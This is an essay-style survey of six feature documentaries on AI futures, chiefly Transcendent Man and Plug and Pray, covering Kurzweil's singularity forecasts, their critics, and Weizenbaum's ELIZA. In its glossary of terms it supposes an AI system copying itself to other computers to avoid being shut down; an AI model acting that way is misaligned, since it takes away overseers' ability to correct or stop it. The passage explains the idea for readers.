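# Feature documentaries on AI futures and risk, 2009 to 2020

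## The six films and the ideas they share

Six feature documentaries about where artificial intelligence (AI) was leading came out between 2009 and 2020, the last of them more than two years before ChatGPT. *Transcendent Man* is a portrait of the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In *Plug and Pray*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum criticises the aims of people who build intelligent robots. Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* is mainly about the internet. *Do You Trust This Computer?* covers the dangers of AI, *iHuman* examines how states and companies use it, and *We Need to Talk About A.I.* considers the prospect of machines more intelligent than people.

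| Film | Director | Country | Running time | First screening | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transcendent Man* | Barry Ptolemy | United States | 95 min at the premiere, 83 on release | 28 April 2009, Tribeca Film Festival, New York | Tour from 3 February 2011; online and cable from 1 March 2011 |
| *Plug and Pray* | Jens Schanze | Germany | 95 min | 26 January 2010, FIPA festival, Biarritz | German cinemas, 11 November 2010 |
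| *Lo and Behold* | Werner Herzog | United States | 98 min | January 2016, Sundance Film Festival, Utah | US cinemas, 19 August 2016 |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Chris Paine | United States | 78 min | 5 April 2018, Regency Village Theatre, Los Angeles | US cinemas, 17 August 2018; video on demand a week later |
| *iHuman* | Tonje Hessen Schei | Norway and Denmark | 99 min | 23 November 2019, IDFA festival, Amsterdam | UK cinemas, 10 December 2020 |
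| *We Need to Talk About A.I.* | Leanne Pooley | New Zealand | 86 min | No festival premiere known | Online, April 2020 |

Reference works date *Transcendent Man* to 2009 or 2011, and both are right. Tribeca's catalogue entry, *Transcendent Man*, lists the world premiere in April 2009 and a length of 95 minutes. The film ran for 84 minutes when the Amsterdam documentary festival showed it that November, according to IDFA's *Transcendent Man*, so Ptolemy had evidently cut it. Most people could not see it until 2011. Ptolemaic Productions' press release, *Transcendent Man, Film Heralding the Coming Singularity, Launches February 2011*, announced a tour, then a digital release, then a DVD on 24 May.

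The Numbers' page for *Do You Trust This Computer?* lists a limited release on 5 April 2018, which is also the date of the Los Angeles premiere. The film was then free online for a weekend before its later cinema release in August, a date given in What Not to Doc's *In Theatres* (2018).

*We Need to Talk About A.I.* is harder to date. The Danish Film Institute lists an online release in Denmark on 6 April 2020. AllMovie gives 22 April 2020 without saying what event the date refers to. Movies Anywhere gives 22 October 2019 beside a 2020 copyright line, and NZ On Screen lists the film under 2021. April 2020 seems the safest choice, because the Danish date refers to a specific release and the producer, GFC Films, also lists 2020.

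Running times also vary, probably because cinema film runs at 24 frames a second and European television at 25, so a television transfer plays about four per cent faster. That would account for the 83 minutes that the Danish Film Institute lists for Pooley's film, and the 95 minutes that Cinephil lists for *iHUMAN*, which ran for 99 minutes in Amsterdam.

### Six terms

The *singularity* is a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human life changes in ways nobody could have forecast. Suppose an AI system takes twelve months to design a better successor, that successor takes six months to design the next, and the next takes three. If the time keeps halving, the endless series fits into two years. This halving is an assumption, and much of the dispute about the singularity is over whether anything in the real world behaves that way.

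The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in a 1993 essay. Kurzweil, who puts the date at 2045, adds the idea that humans merge with the machines. The films' publicity contains both versions. Tribeca's entry for *Transcendent Man* described a time when humans and machines fuse, while GFC Films' synopsis of Pooley's film describes computers designing ever smarter computers without human help. The difference matters because the new intelligence may overtake people unless they merge with the machines and share in it.

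*Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death. An implant that restores memory after a stroke is ordinary medicine, but giving one to a healthy person so they can remember every page of every book would be transhumanist. Kurzweil connects transhumanism with the singularity. Felicia Ptolemy, who produced *Transcendent Man*, describes the singularity in *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man* as a time of such rapid change that people will have to enhance themselves with AI to keep up.

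Kempler, in *iHuman Review*, defines *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a hypothetical machine intelligence that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can. A program that plays only chess is not AGI, however well it plays, but one that could also learn contract law and plan a hospital's staffing would come close.

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Such a system would beat the best physicists at physics and the best negotiators at negotiation. The New Zealand Film Commission's blurb for *We Need to Talk About A.I* describes it as potentially "the single biggest threat to humanity that has ever existed".

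*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers when its operators try to shut it down. Paine raised this worry in Papercut Films' press kit for *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), asking "can we control what we've created?"

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. An engineered virus that could kill everyone is an existential risk, but a war that kills a million people is not, because humanity would recover. Filmmakers often use the phrase more loosely. Paine's *Director's Statement* (2018) describes the biggest concern of *Do You Trust This Computer?* as the "existential threat" from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. Such weapons could kill huge numbers of people, but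 that alone would not make them an existential risk in the strict sense.

People who fear AI usually join these terms into one argument. Researchers build AGI, the AGI helps to design a superintelligence, people lose control of it, and humanity loses its future. Each step needs its own defence, because someone can think AGI likely and still doubt that it would improve itself quickly, or expect a superintelligence and believe that engineers will be able to control it. Kurzweil accepts the first two steps but is hopeful that the last two won't happen.

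### What happened around the films

The films came out over eleven years, and the subject changed a great deal in that time.

- September 2005: Viking published Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The book rests on the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil's claim that information technology improves exponentially because each generation helps to build the next.
- 2012: A neural network built at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. It used deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple units learns from large numbers of examples, and the method soon took over much of AI research. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who built the network, later appeared in *iHuman*.
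- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they might get only one chance to prevent this.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published two open letters. The January letter called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. The July letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.
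- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many experts had expected that to take another decade.
- March 2018: Newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent.

*Transcendent Man* and *Plug and Pray* thus belong to the time before deep learning. Schanze's crew worked from 2006 to 2009, and Weizenbaum died in March 2008, before they had finished. *Lo and Behold* premiered about two months before the match against Lee. *Do You Trust This Computer?* opened less than three weeks after the Cambridge Analytica reports, but Paine had not made it in response to them. According to Papercut Films' press kit, the idea was about three years old by then, so it dates from roughly the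 time of the open letters. Because production takes years, a release date is a poor guide to what a director knew while filming.

### How such a film gets made and sold

The filmmakers funded these six documentaries in several ways. The Ptolemys read *The Singularity Is Near* in 2006, licensed the rights from Kurzweil and raised money from investors. According to Felicia Ptolemy, Kurzweil had no creative input and first saw the film two weeks before the premiere.

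In Europe, much of the funding is public. filmportal.de names the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk as co-producer of *Plug & Pray*, along with four German public funds. Cinephil lists the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and the French-German partnership ARTE/ZDF as backers of *iHuman*, as well as arts funds, foundations and the European Union's Creative Europe programme. Broadcasters that put money in early normally get the right to show the finished film. Pooley's film also had state support, through a screen production grant listed by the New Zealand Film Commission.

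NetScout, a company that sells network management software, sponsored *Lo and Behold*. The film started as a series of YouTube shorts paid for by the company, and according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *Werner Herzog film follows internet from its birth at UCLA* (2016), Herzog then decided the subject was big enough for a feature. NetScout's name appears above the title. The company had a commercial stake in the subject because it also sells tools to protect networks, which it advertised on its page about the film.

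The filmmakers mostly shot interviews. *Transcendent Man* followed Kurzweil for two years through more than 25 cities and interviewed over 70 other people. The film runs about an hour and a half, so most of them cannot have had much time on screen. The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* credits 26 people in 78 minutes, an average of at most three minutes each. *Plug and Pray* has only eight credited participants, and Schanze filmed in Berlin, Boston, Genoa, Munich and Osaka.

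Interviews alone make for a dull film, and machines that don't exist yet can't be filmed, so directors add laboratory footage, archive material, animation and science fiction. What Not to Doc noted that Paine used clips from *The Terminator* and from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew. Hessen Schei commissioned computer graphics of a shape that grows and changes by itself, which IDFA's *iHuman* describes as guiding the viewer through the film. Pooley's narrator for *We Need to Talk About A.I.* was Keir Dullea, who played the astronaut facing that computer in *2001*. Viewers understand clips like these quickly, but the clips also make them think of a fictional machine while an expert is talking about a real one.

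A finished film usually goes to a festival first, where critics review it and distributors decide whether to buy it. A sales agent negotiates for the producers, often country by country, and takes a commission. Screen Daily reported that Magnolia bought the worldwide rights to *Lo and Behold* from the sales agent Submarine around the Sundance premiere, apparently beating several offers from streaming services, and planned to resell the rights for other countries at the Berlin film market a month later. The British Council's entry for *iHuman* lists three companies, one for the United States, one for Norway and one for everywhere else.

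*Transcendent Man* did not find a buyer at Tribeca in the spring of 2009. Cinetic Media was the sales agent, and Felicia Ptolemy recalls every major distributor coming to a screening. But it was the middle of the financial crisis, and the distributors either had no money to spend or did not know how to market the film. The Ptolemys released it themselves almost two years later, with help from the talent agency WME. They rented venues outright, a practice known as four-walling, and Kurzweil gave a talk at each screening. They also dropped the customary gaps between cinema, home video and television releases, which distributors call windows. The film reached iTunes and cable during the tour, and Netflix later that year.

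Paine's film was also self-distributed, again with Cinetic involved. It went from cinemas to video on demand in about a week, according to What Not to Doc's *On VOD* (2018).

Television broadcasters and schools often want shorter versions. German Documentaries offered *Plug and Pray* at 90 or 58 minutes, and ROCO Films offers *iHuman* at 90 or 60, so two viewers of the same film may have seen rather different selections of its interviews.

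Documentaries on AI still usually premiere at festivals. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, covered the 2026 Sundance premiere of *The A.I. Doc*, two months before it opened in cinemas, and the British Council's *AI* lists a Tribeca premiere that year for *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*. The last two of the six films reached the public during the pandemic. Taylor (2020), reviewing *iHuman* under that title, announced an eight-week run in independent British cinemas, more than a year after the film screened in Amsterdam. *We Need to Talk About A.I.* went online in Denmark in April 2020, when cinemas in much of the world were shut.

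## The singularity as a promise: Transcendent Man (2009)

Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* is a portrait of Ray Kurzweil that mixes his forecasts with his life story. At the start, Kurzweil sits in silhouette and tries to imagine what people feel in their last moments. He says it is "such a profoundly sad, lonely feeling that I really can't bear it", then adds more cheerfully, "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die." John Rennie describes the scene in *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, his early 2011 review for Scientific American, and thinks it sums up the film well.

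Much of the feeling in the film comes from Kurzweil's memories of his father, Fredric, a composer who died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil has kept his father's papers and music. He hopes future machines will use them, along with DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew Fredric, to produce a copy of him. The film also covers Kurzweil's own health. Resilience's *Kurzweil* (2011) notes that he has open heart surgery during the film. He also takes 200 pills a day, hoping to stay alive until medicine improves. According to IDFA, his wife remarks on his incredible capacity for taking them.

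Kurzweil's inventions give viewers a reason to take him seriously. Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, recorded his account of them for the Computer History Museum less than three months after the film's premiere. Kurzweil had written software that could read print in any typeface, but he had no good use for it until a blind man sitting next to him on a plane told him that reading ordinary print was his only real difficulty. This led to a machine that read books aloud. Stevie Wonder took home the first one in 1976, and a later conversation with Wonder led to an electronic keyboard that could pass for a grand piano.

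These machines also reflect how Kurzweil thinks about minds. To recognise a capital A, his software looked for features that every A shares, such as a closed loop at the top and an opening at the bottom. Kurzweil believes that human intelligence is mainly the ability to find such patterns, and that the brain does this by methods engineers can learn and copy.

Ptolemy admired his subject from the beginning. He considered *The Singularity Is Near* one of the most profound books ever written, and Kurzweil joined him for a public discussion after the Tribeca screening on 28 April 2009. (The Kurzweil Library's *Transcendent Man film premieres at Tribeca Film Festival* (2009) lists that screening separately and gives 25 April as the date of the premiere itself.)

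### Kurzweil's argument

Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the Center for Bits and Atoms at MIT, says in the film that everybody accepts the steps Kurzweil starts from but nobody accepts his conclusions, because "they just seem crazy".

1. Information technology improves exponentially, in line with the law of accelerating returns.
2. The improvement continues even when a particular technology, such as the silicon chip, reaches its limits.
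3. With enough computing power and enough knowledge of the brain, engineers will match human intelligence by 2029.
4. People will merge with these machines through genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and will stop ageing and dying.

Kurzweil likes to introduce exponential growth by pointing out that 30 steps of one add up to 30, while doubling 30 times gives about a billion. He thinks human intuition is linear because our ancestors mostly had to predict where a moving animal would be in a few seconds. He believes this leads even good scientists to underestimate what technology will do in 20 years.

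The exercise leaves out how long each doubling takes, and this matters a great deal:

| Time per doubling | Doublings in 30 years | Growth over 30 years | Years needed for a billionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | 1,073,741,824 times | 30 |
| 18 months | 20 | 1,048,576 times | 45 |
| 24 months | 15 | 32,768 times | 60 |

Adding six months to each doubling reduces the final result by a factor of about a thousand. Growth is exponential in every row, so a critic can accept the law of accelerating returns and still think Kurzweil's dates are 15 or 30 years too early. The delay matters mainly because Kurzweil, who was 61 when the film premiered, expects to be alive for the singularity.

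Kurzweil's own figures imply that the doublings have to come faster and faster. He told Spicer that the computation a dollar buys had grown a trillionfold over about 110 years, which is 40 doublings, or one every 33 months on average. He also compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 he had used as a student at MIT in the late 1960s. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold improvement in roughly 40 years, or a doubling every 16 months. He expected the next billionfold improvement to take only 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. Evidence that computers have improved at a steady exponential rate would therefore not be enough to support his dates.

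Kurzweil answers the objection that trends end by arguing that this one has already outlived several technologies. Engineers built computers from electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to transistors and the growth continued. Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limit around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace them. He adds that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars visibly slowed the growth.

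This is a reasonable argument, though four successful handovers don't guarantee a fifth. Extrapolations of this kind can miss badly. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist at Xiamen University in China who also appears in the film, extrapolated from the shrinking of transistors to one bit per atom by about 2020. That would put a trillion trillion bits in a handheld device, and nobody has built anything close to it.

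Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected in a 2005 column to extending trend lines very far into the future. He guessed that human-like machine intelligence could be a century away and immortality at least a thousand years. Fight Aging!'s *Knee-Jerk Skepticism* (2005), a reply by a life-extension advocate, complained that these figures rested only on Shermer's opinion. The complaint seems fair. Kurzweil at least shows how he gets his dates, so people can check them.

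### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil estimates that simulating a human brain takes about 10 million billion calculations per second. He multiplies the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections by the 200 or so calculations that each performs per second. The product is 20 million billion, which is close enough for a rough estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2019.

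De Garis arrives at almost the same total by assuming ten times as many connections, each working at a twentieth of the speed. These differences nearly cancel out, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both men also assume that the relevant computation happens at the connections. If a lot of it happens inside each neuron, the real requirement could be much higher.

A more basic problem is that a computer can be as fast as a brain without being intelligent. De Garis himself wrote that the best supercomputers of the time were close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent by human standards, because nobody knew how the brain used its circuits. Kurzweil accepts this too. He called the hardware forecast uncontroversial and said that the more interesting question was "will we have the software?"

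Kurzweil's answer in 2009 was that engineers would learn how to write the software by studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and researchers had already modelled about 20 brain regions, including parts of the auditory and visual cortex. He did not think engineers would have to copy every detail. An engineer who knows what the auditory cortex does to a sound can write a program that does the same thing without copying the chemistry that keeps the cells alive. He therefore expected a full set of models by 2029, when a machine would be able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test. In this test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

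The argument's weak point is its assumption that more data brings more understanding. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but when the film premiered 23 years later, nobody had turned the map into a complete simulation of the worm. Scans can double in resolution every year while the theory needed to interpret them advances slowly, or stalls until someone has an idea that the scans can't provide.

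Kurzweil also mentioned a third ingredient, education. He said an artificial mind would have to learn, and that everything it needed to read was already on the internet. He said much less about this than about the brain, yet AI developers have since got much further by training large networks on text than by copying brain regions. His 2029 date looks far less eccentric in late 2026 than it did in 2009.

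Kurzweil expects machines to surpass human intelligence soon after they reach it, because they already remember more accurately than people and can pass skills to one another about a million times faster than people can by talking. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, his 2005 book predicts that machines will then begin to design their own successors and, almost instantly by human standards, approach the physical limits of computation. The predicted speed needs a separate argument, because a machine might design a better chip in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to build the factory to make it.

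### From intelligence to immortality

Kurzweil expects three technologies to help end death: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let doctors rewrite the body's instructions to stop disease and ageing. Nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would produce nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that repair the body from inside and connect the brain to the internet. By robotics Kurzweil mainly means AI, which would extend people's intelligence and eventually hold a backup of their minds. According to Nonfics, a film site that reviewed the documentary favourably some years later, he expects nanobots in the blood within 20 years.

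Kurzweil's figures for nanobots are inconsistent. In the interview with Spicer, he started from an existing brain implant for Parkinson's disease, which was about the size of a pea. He said that technology shrinks a hundredfold in volume every decade, and therefore 100,000-fold in 25 years, by which time such an implant would be the size of a blood cell. But a pea is roughly a thousand times as wide as a red blood cell, so it has about a billion times the volume. At his rate, a billionfold reduction takes 45 years, so the blood-cell implant would arrive in about 2054, when he would be 106, instead of 2034. Besides being small enough, a nanobot also needs power, a way to steer, and a way to avoid attack by the immune system.

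Even a superintelligence might take a long time to solve ageing. Suppose it invents a drug that adds 30 years to human life. Doctors would have to wait for people to grow old before they could be sure that it worked and did no harm, and the law of accelerating returns doesn't make people age faster. Perhaps a good enough simulation of the body could replace the trial, but that discovery would also have to come in time.

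Rennie, in Scientific American, adds several objections from biology. Kurzweil claims that biological evolution speeds up exponentially like technology, which many biologists consider nonsense. He talks about genes as software without discussing where the comparison fails. The science behind his supplements sometimes depends on a selective reading of the research. He also doesn't engage with neuroscientists' extensive objections to uploading, the transfer of a person's memories and consciousness to a computer.

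Uploading also raises a question of identity that better technology would not settle. Marcelo Gleiser (2017), a physicist writing about transhumanists, asks whether the thing that lived forever would really be you. If a computer can run one copy of someone's memories, it can run two, and they can't both be the same person as the original. The copy may preserve a detailed record of a patient who dies, without extending that patient's life.

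This problem is severe in the plan for Fredric Kurzweil, because most of what was in his head is gone. The machine would have to fill the gaps with whatever seemed plausible to the people who remembered him, so the copy would convince his son largely because it came from his son's memories. Rennie wonders why Kurzweil would accept "such a thin simulacrum" as his father. Kurzweil told Spicer that no instrument could ever show whether a machine was conscious without building in some philosopher's assumptions. He predicts that future machines will persuade people that they are conscious, but persuading people would not show that his father had come back.

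Center for Immortality's *Ray Kurzweil's Transcendent Man* (2009) relays Ptolemy's account of a lecture visit to Brazil, where listeners raised the more practical worry that ordinary people might never be able to afford such treatment. Kurzweil's reply is that information technology gets cheap quickly, and he pointed out in 2009 that half the world already had mobile phones. This answer works well for phones but less well for a technology that makes its users more intelligent, because those who get it first could use the advantage to stay ahead.

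### The objectors in the film

William Hurlbut, a physician at Stanford, speaks for biology. He thinks that the subject calls for more moderation than Kurzweil shows, and he warns of tragedy. David Cowan, a venture capitalist who saw the film at the invitation of Kurzweil's son Ethan, dismissed him in MIT Technology Review because Hurlbut eventually mentions that he is a Christian. That is a poor reason. Hurlbut's faith may explain why he dislikes the project, but his doubts about the biology are right or wrong regardless, and Rennie shares some of them on purely scientific grounds. (Joseph Weizenbaum, in *Plug and Pray*, objects to the aim of such work.)

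De Garis believes that artificial intellects, which he calls artilects, are coming and that people will go to war over them. He calculates that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process information a trillion trillion trillion times as fast as a brain. In *The Artilect War* he divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to prevent it because an artilect might exterminate people as pests. The Terrans would lose once artilects exist, so they have to strike first. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves in advance. De Garis expects the war to kill billions of people in the second half of this century.

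De Garis and Kurzweil disagree mainly about merging. Kurzweil thinks there will be no war between people and machines because people will have become partly machine. De Garis calls such people Cyborgs and thinks merging would bring the war closer, because he expects the Terrans to kill Cyborgs too. A small amount of nanotechnology could give a human brain so much extra processing power that a Terran would consider an enhanced neighbour as dangerous as an artilect.

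De Garis's argument about the first strike is a real insight, and it doesn't depend on his figures for artilects. His forecast of billions of deaths is much weaker. He extrapolates from about one million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and between 50 and 100 million in the Second, but no war since 1945 has come near the Second World War's toll. He also reports that when he asks his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects, they usually split about evenly. But people who attend a lecture on artilects may not be typical, and a split vote doesn't show that either side would kill over the question.

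Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, had electrodes implanted in his arm in 2002 and is enthusiastic about merging with machines. He sees the singularity as the point at which humans lose control to intelligent machines, and he warns that people who stay merely human could end up subservient to those machines, living rather like farm animals. This makes the offer of enhancement look less generous than it does when Kurzweil presents it, because someone who has to accept an implant or live like livestock isn't choosing freely.

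Ben Goertzel, an AI engineer who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence, shares the transhumanist vision but admits it could end in a dystopia. Kurzweil conceded to Spicer that AI at or above the human level could wipe out humanity unless its makers gave it human values, and said that only a still smarter AI on our side could protect us from a hostile one. But that second AI would also need the right values, so a failure to build them into the first would probably affect both.

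He also hoped for a "technological immune system" against engineered viruses, modelled on the way antivirus companies respond to malicious software. He said the antivirus response worked so well that nobody had taken down any portion of the internet for even a second in ten years. This was wrong, because a worm called Slammer had cut off internet access in much of South Korea for hours in January 2003.

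### What reviewers made of it

The film got more attention from scientific magazines than documentaries usually do. Amanda Gefter reviewed it for *New Scientist* within two weeks of the Tribeca screenings, and Shermer reviewed it for *Science* in April 2011 under the title *The Immortalist*.

Reviewers disagreed most about whether Ptolemy had been fair. In a *Variety* film review, Barker (2009) called the film well made and insightful but wished that it weren't "so transparently on [Kurzweil's] side". DVD Talk's reviewer found it even-handed. Rennie's account in *Scientific American* suggests how both could be right. Ptolemy gives Kurzweil's critics time to speak but never shows anyone arguing with Kurzweil directly, so viewers can't tell who has the better reasons. Such an argument would have been easy to arrange, since De Garis and Kurzweil had already discussed artilects in a BBC programme,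 *Human V2.0*.

*Singularity Schtick*, in *Scientific American*, called *Transcendent Man* a "vanity documentary" made by Kurzweil himself. That is inaccurate, since the Ptolemys made it and, by Felicia Ptolemy's account, gave him no say in the content. The better criticism is that the filmmakers were admirers with full access to Kurzweil and didn't need his instructions to make a flattering film.

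Critics also disagreed about the film's treatment of Kurzweil's psychology. Reason's *Briefly Noted* complained that the film says too much about why he wants the singularity and too little about how it would work. Rennie thought that Ptolemy had not explored the psychology far enough, because nobody in the film asks whether the death of Kurzweil's father, Fredric, might explain Kurzweil's certainty that the singularity will come in time. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Shermer (2005) had noticed the same habit in religious and secular prophets, who always count themselves among the chosen few.

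Kurzweil could be right that the future he badly wants is coming, but his wanting it is a good reason to check his dates with particular care. For example, the date from his nanobot calculation is about 20 years too early by his own numbers.

Commentators repeatedly compared Kurzweil's ideas to religion. In the *Newsweek* article *I, Robot* (2009), the biologist P. Z. Myers called them "New Age spiritualism", and an essayist in The New York Review of Books saw clear similarities to older religious ideas. Ptolemy evidently didn't mind the association. He included the futurist Kevin Kelly, who calls Kurzweil a "modern-day prophet" who is wrong. Kelly thinks Kurzweil is right about the direction of technology but much too optimistic about the timing. In the film's last line, Kurzweil says that his answer to whether God exists is "Not yet."

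Kurzweil answered some of his critics in person during the 2011 tour. When a member of the New York audience asked what he had got wrong, he said he had reviewed his past predictions and found about 86 per cent of them correct. Pressed for a mistake, he named self-driving cars, which he had expected to be common by then, but quickly added that Google's test cars had already driven more than 225,000 kilometres. Rennie had also reviewed the predictions and rated them lower. He concluded that Kurzweil regards his errors as predictions that have not come true yet.

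Another viewer asked about a scene in which a caller to a broadcast interview labels Kurzweil a crackpot and the camera stays on his sad face. The viewer wanted to know why the word had hurt him. Kurzweil asked why the viewer thought it had. "The film didn't show my actual reaction," he said. Ptolemy was on stage with him and did not comment.

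## The case against intelligent machines: Plug and Pray (2010)

Kurzweil appears again in Jens Schanze's *Plug and Pray*, this time as the opponent. The central figure is Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired professor of computer science who thinks much of his old field has the wrong aims. *Plug & Pray*, a guide to the film for German schools (Baute, Stiletto, Busche and colleagues, 2010), describes the opening scene, in which Weizenbaum sits in his Berlin flat with a new laptop and can't get it to do what he wants. The film's title is a pun on "plug and play", the advertising phrase for equipment that works as soon as someone connects it. filmportal.de gives the working title as *Der Zauberlehrling*, which is also the title of Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom and then can't make it stop.

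In *Alte Liebe rostet*, a review for the German weekly Jungle World, Hutter (2011) remarks that viewers who don't recognise Weizenbaum may wonder why an old man's trouble with a laptop should interest them. They later learn that he helped build one of the first computers.

### From Berlin to MIT

Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin, where his father was a master furrier. He was ten when the Nazis took power, and he had to leave his grammar school for a Jewish one. There he made friends with a boy from a poor eastern European Jewish family. His father was furious when he brought the boy home. In *Joseph Weizenbaum 1923*, a thesis on his life and work, Matzat (2009) describes his father's reaction as Weizenbaum's first personal experience of antisemitism.

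The family fled to the United States in 1936 and settled in Detroit. Weizenbaum spoke no English at first, but he could do mathematics without much of it. He later said that everything in his life had to do with his emigration, which had left him sceptical of apparent certainties and of doctrines that promise salvation.

Weizenbaum studied mathematics at Wayne University in Detroit, which wanted a computer but couldn't afford one, so he and a small group built one. In the film he calls this one of the great moments of his life. In 1955 he joined General Electric, where he worked on a computer system for the Bank of America. He moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, became a full professor in 1970 and retired in 1988. He later moved back to Berlin.

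### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966 Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often called the first chatbot. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, he named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a lady. Users typed to ELIZA on an electric typewriter connected to the computer, which typed its replies, so several descriptions of the film are wrong to call it a speech recognition program.

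*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program in which key words trigger rules for taking a sentence apart, and other rules put together a reply. If a user types "I am worried about my brother," the program finds the key word "my", picks out whatever comes next, and inserts it into a ready-made phrase to print "Tell me more about your brother." If the user then types "He always criticises me," the program finds "always" and prints a stock question such as "Can you think of an example?" When it finds no key word, it prints "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

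The replies seem attentive, but the program contains no information about brothers. If the user had typed "I can't find my keys," the same rule would have produced "Tell me more about your keys."

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a script called DOCTOR that made it parody a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. The role suited a program with no knowledge, because users would assume a therapist had a reason for asking questions that would seem odd from a stranger, such as what they meant by "brother", and so they supplied most of the intelligence in the conversation.

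People took the parody more seriously than Weizenbaum had expected. Some asked him to leave the room while they told the program intimate things. Seton Hill University's page on ELIZA quotes the chatbot designer Richard Wallace's account that Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn he could read the logs of her conversations. Some psychologists thought such programs could take over part of their counselling work. This alarmed Weizenbaum even more, because psychologists should have known what a therapist does that ELIZA couldn't.

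The evidence for a mass delusion is thin, however. In *Schlecht gealtert* (2022), an essay for which he reread Weizenbaum's best-known book, the historian Philipp Sarasin notes that Weizenbaum claimed even brief contact with ELIZA could induce delusional thinking in normal people but never backed this up. Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise a little contrived, since he had designed the program to imitate a therapist. Users' desire for privacy proves little about what they believed, because people also want to keep their diaries private without thinking that a diary understands them.

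Weizenbaum's broader conclusion was that most of the harm computers might do would come from the abilities people attributed to them, regardless of what the machines could actually do. A hospital that believed ELIZA could do a therapist's work might dismiss its therapists, and its patients would suffer even if the program had never fooled them.

### Judgment and calculation

Weizenbaum made his case in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Calculating means following rules until they produce a result. Judgment also requires knowing what the result will mean to the people it affects, which Weizenbaum thought people learn only by living a human life.

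His first claim was that computers would never understand people. They could combine symbols but not understand what the symbols meant. He wrote of hearing with a "third ear" and of living truths that no standard of proof could capture, and he said no computer could simulate this kind of understanding. Nobody can test that claim. If the understanding he had in mind is beyond all proof, then nothing a machine or a person does could count as evidence of it.

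Weizenbaum's moral claim is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. He held that people should not give certain decisions to computers, even if computers could make them. Two of his main examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists. He would still object to a computer that set prison sentences more consistently than any judge, because someone facing ten years in prison should hear the sentence from a person who understands what losing ten years of life means and has to answer for the decision.

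This principle could harm the people it is meant to protect. If human judges make more mistakes than the computer, keeping them will send some people to prison who would otherwise have stayed free. Weizenbaum's defenders have to say how many such mistakes they would accept to preserve human hearings.

One compromise is to let the computer recommend a sentence and the judge decide. But Weizenbaum worried that hardly anyone understood large programs any more, sometimes not even the programmers. A judge who can't follow the reasoning can only accept the recommendation or ignore it. Sarasin is unconvinced, since people use plenty of tools without knowing how they work. That is true, but a driver who knows nothing about engines can still tell that the car has broken down, while a judge may have no comparable sign that a sentence is wrong.

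According to Labocine's *Plug and Pray*, Weizenbaum also warns in the film that the more responsibilities people give to computers, the more they will come to see themselves as mere machines. In the book he traced this back to the clock. He wrote that living by hours and minutes gave people a new reality, which was poorer than the old one because it replaced direct experience. Sarasin regards this as conservative nostalgia. He adds that Weizenbaum barely noticed the personal computer, which enthusiasts were then developing as a weapon against the large machines of companies and governments.

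Sarasin's most interesting objection is that the book contradicts itself. If a computer understands nothing and only follows its programmer's logic, the power seems to belong to the programmer. I think Weizenbaum could reply that a thing can influence people without understanding anything, as a horoscope does when someone cancels a journey because of it.

### Schanze's film and the researchers' replies

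Schanze had no particular interest in AI before he met Weizenbaum in 2005. He first thought of making a portrait of him, then widened the film to include the researchers whose work Weizenbaum criticised. The film has no narrator. Schanze interviews people or watches them at work, and conveys his opinion through the choice and order of scenes.

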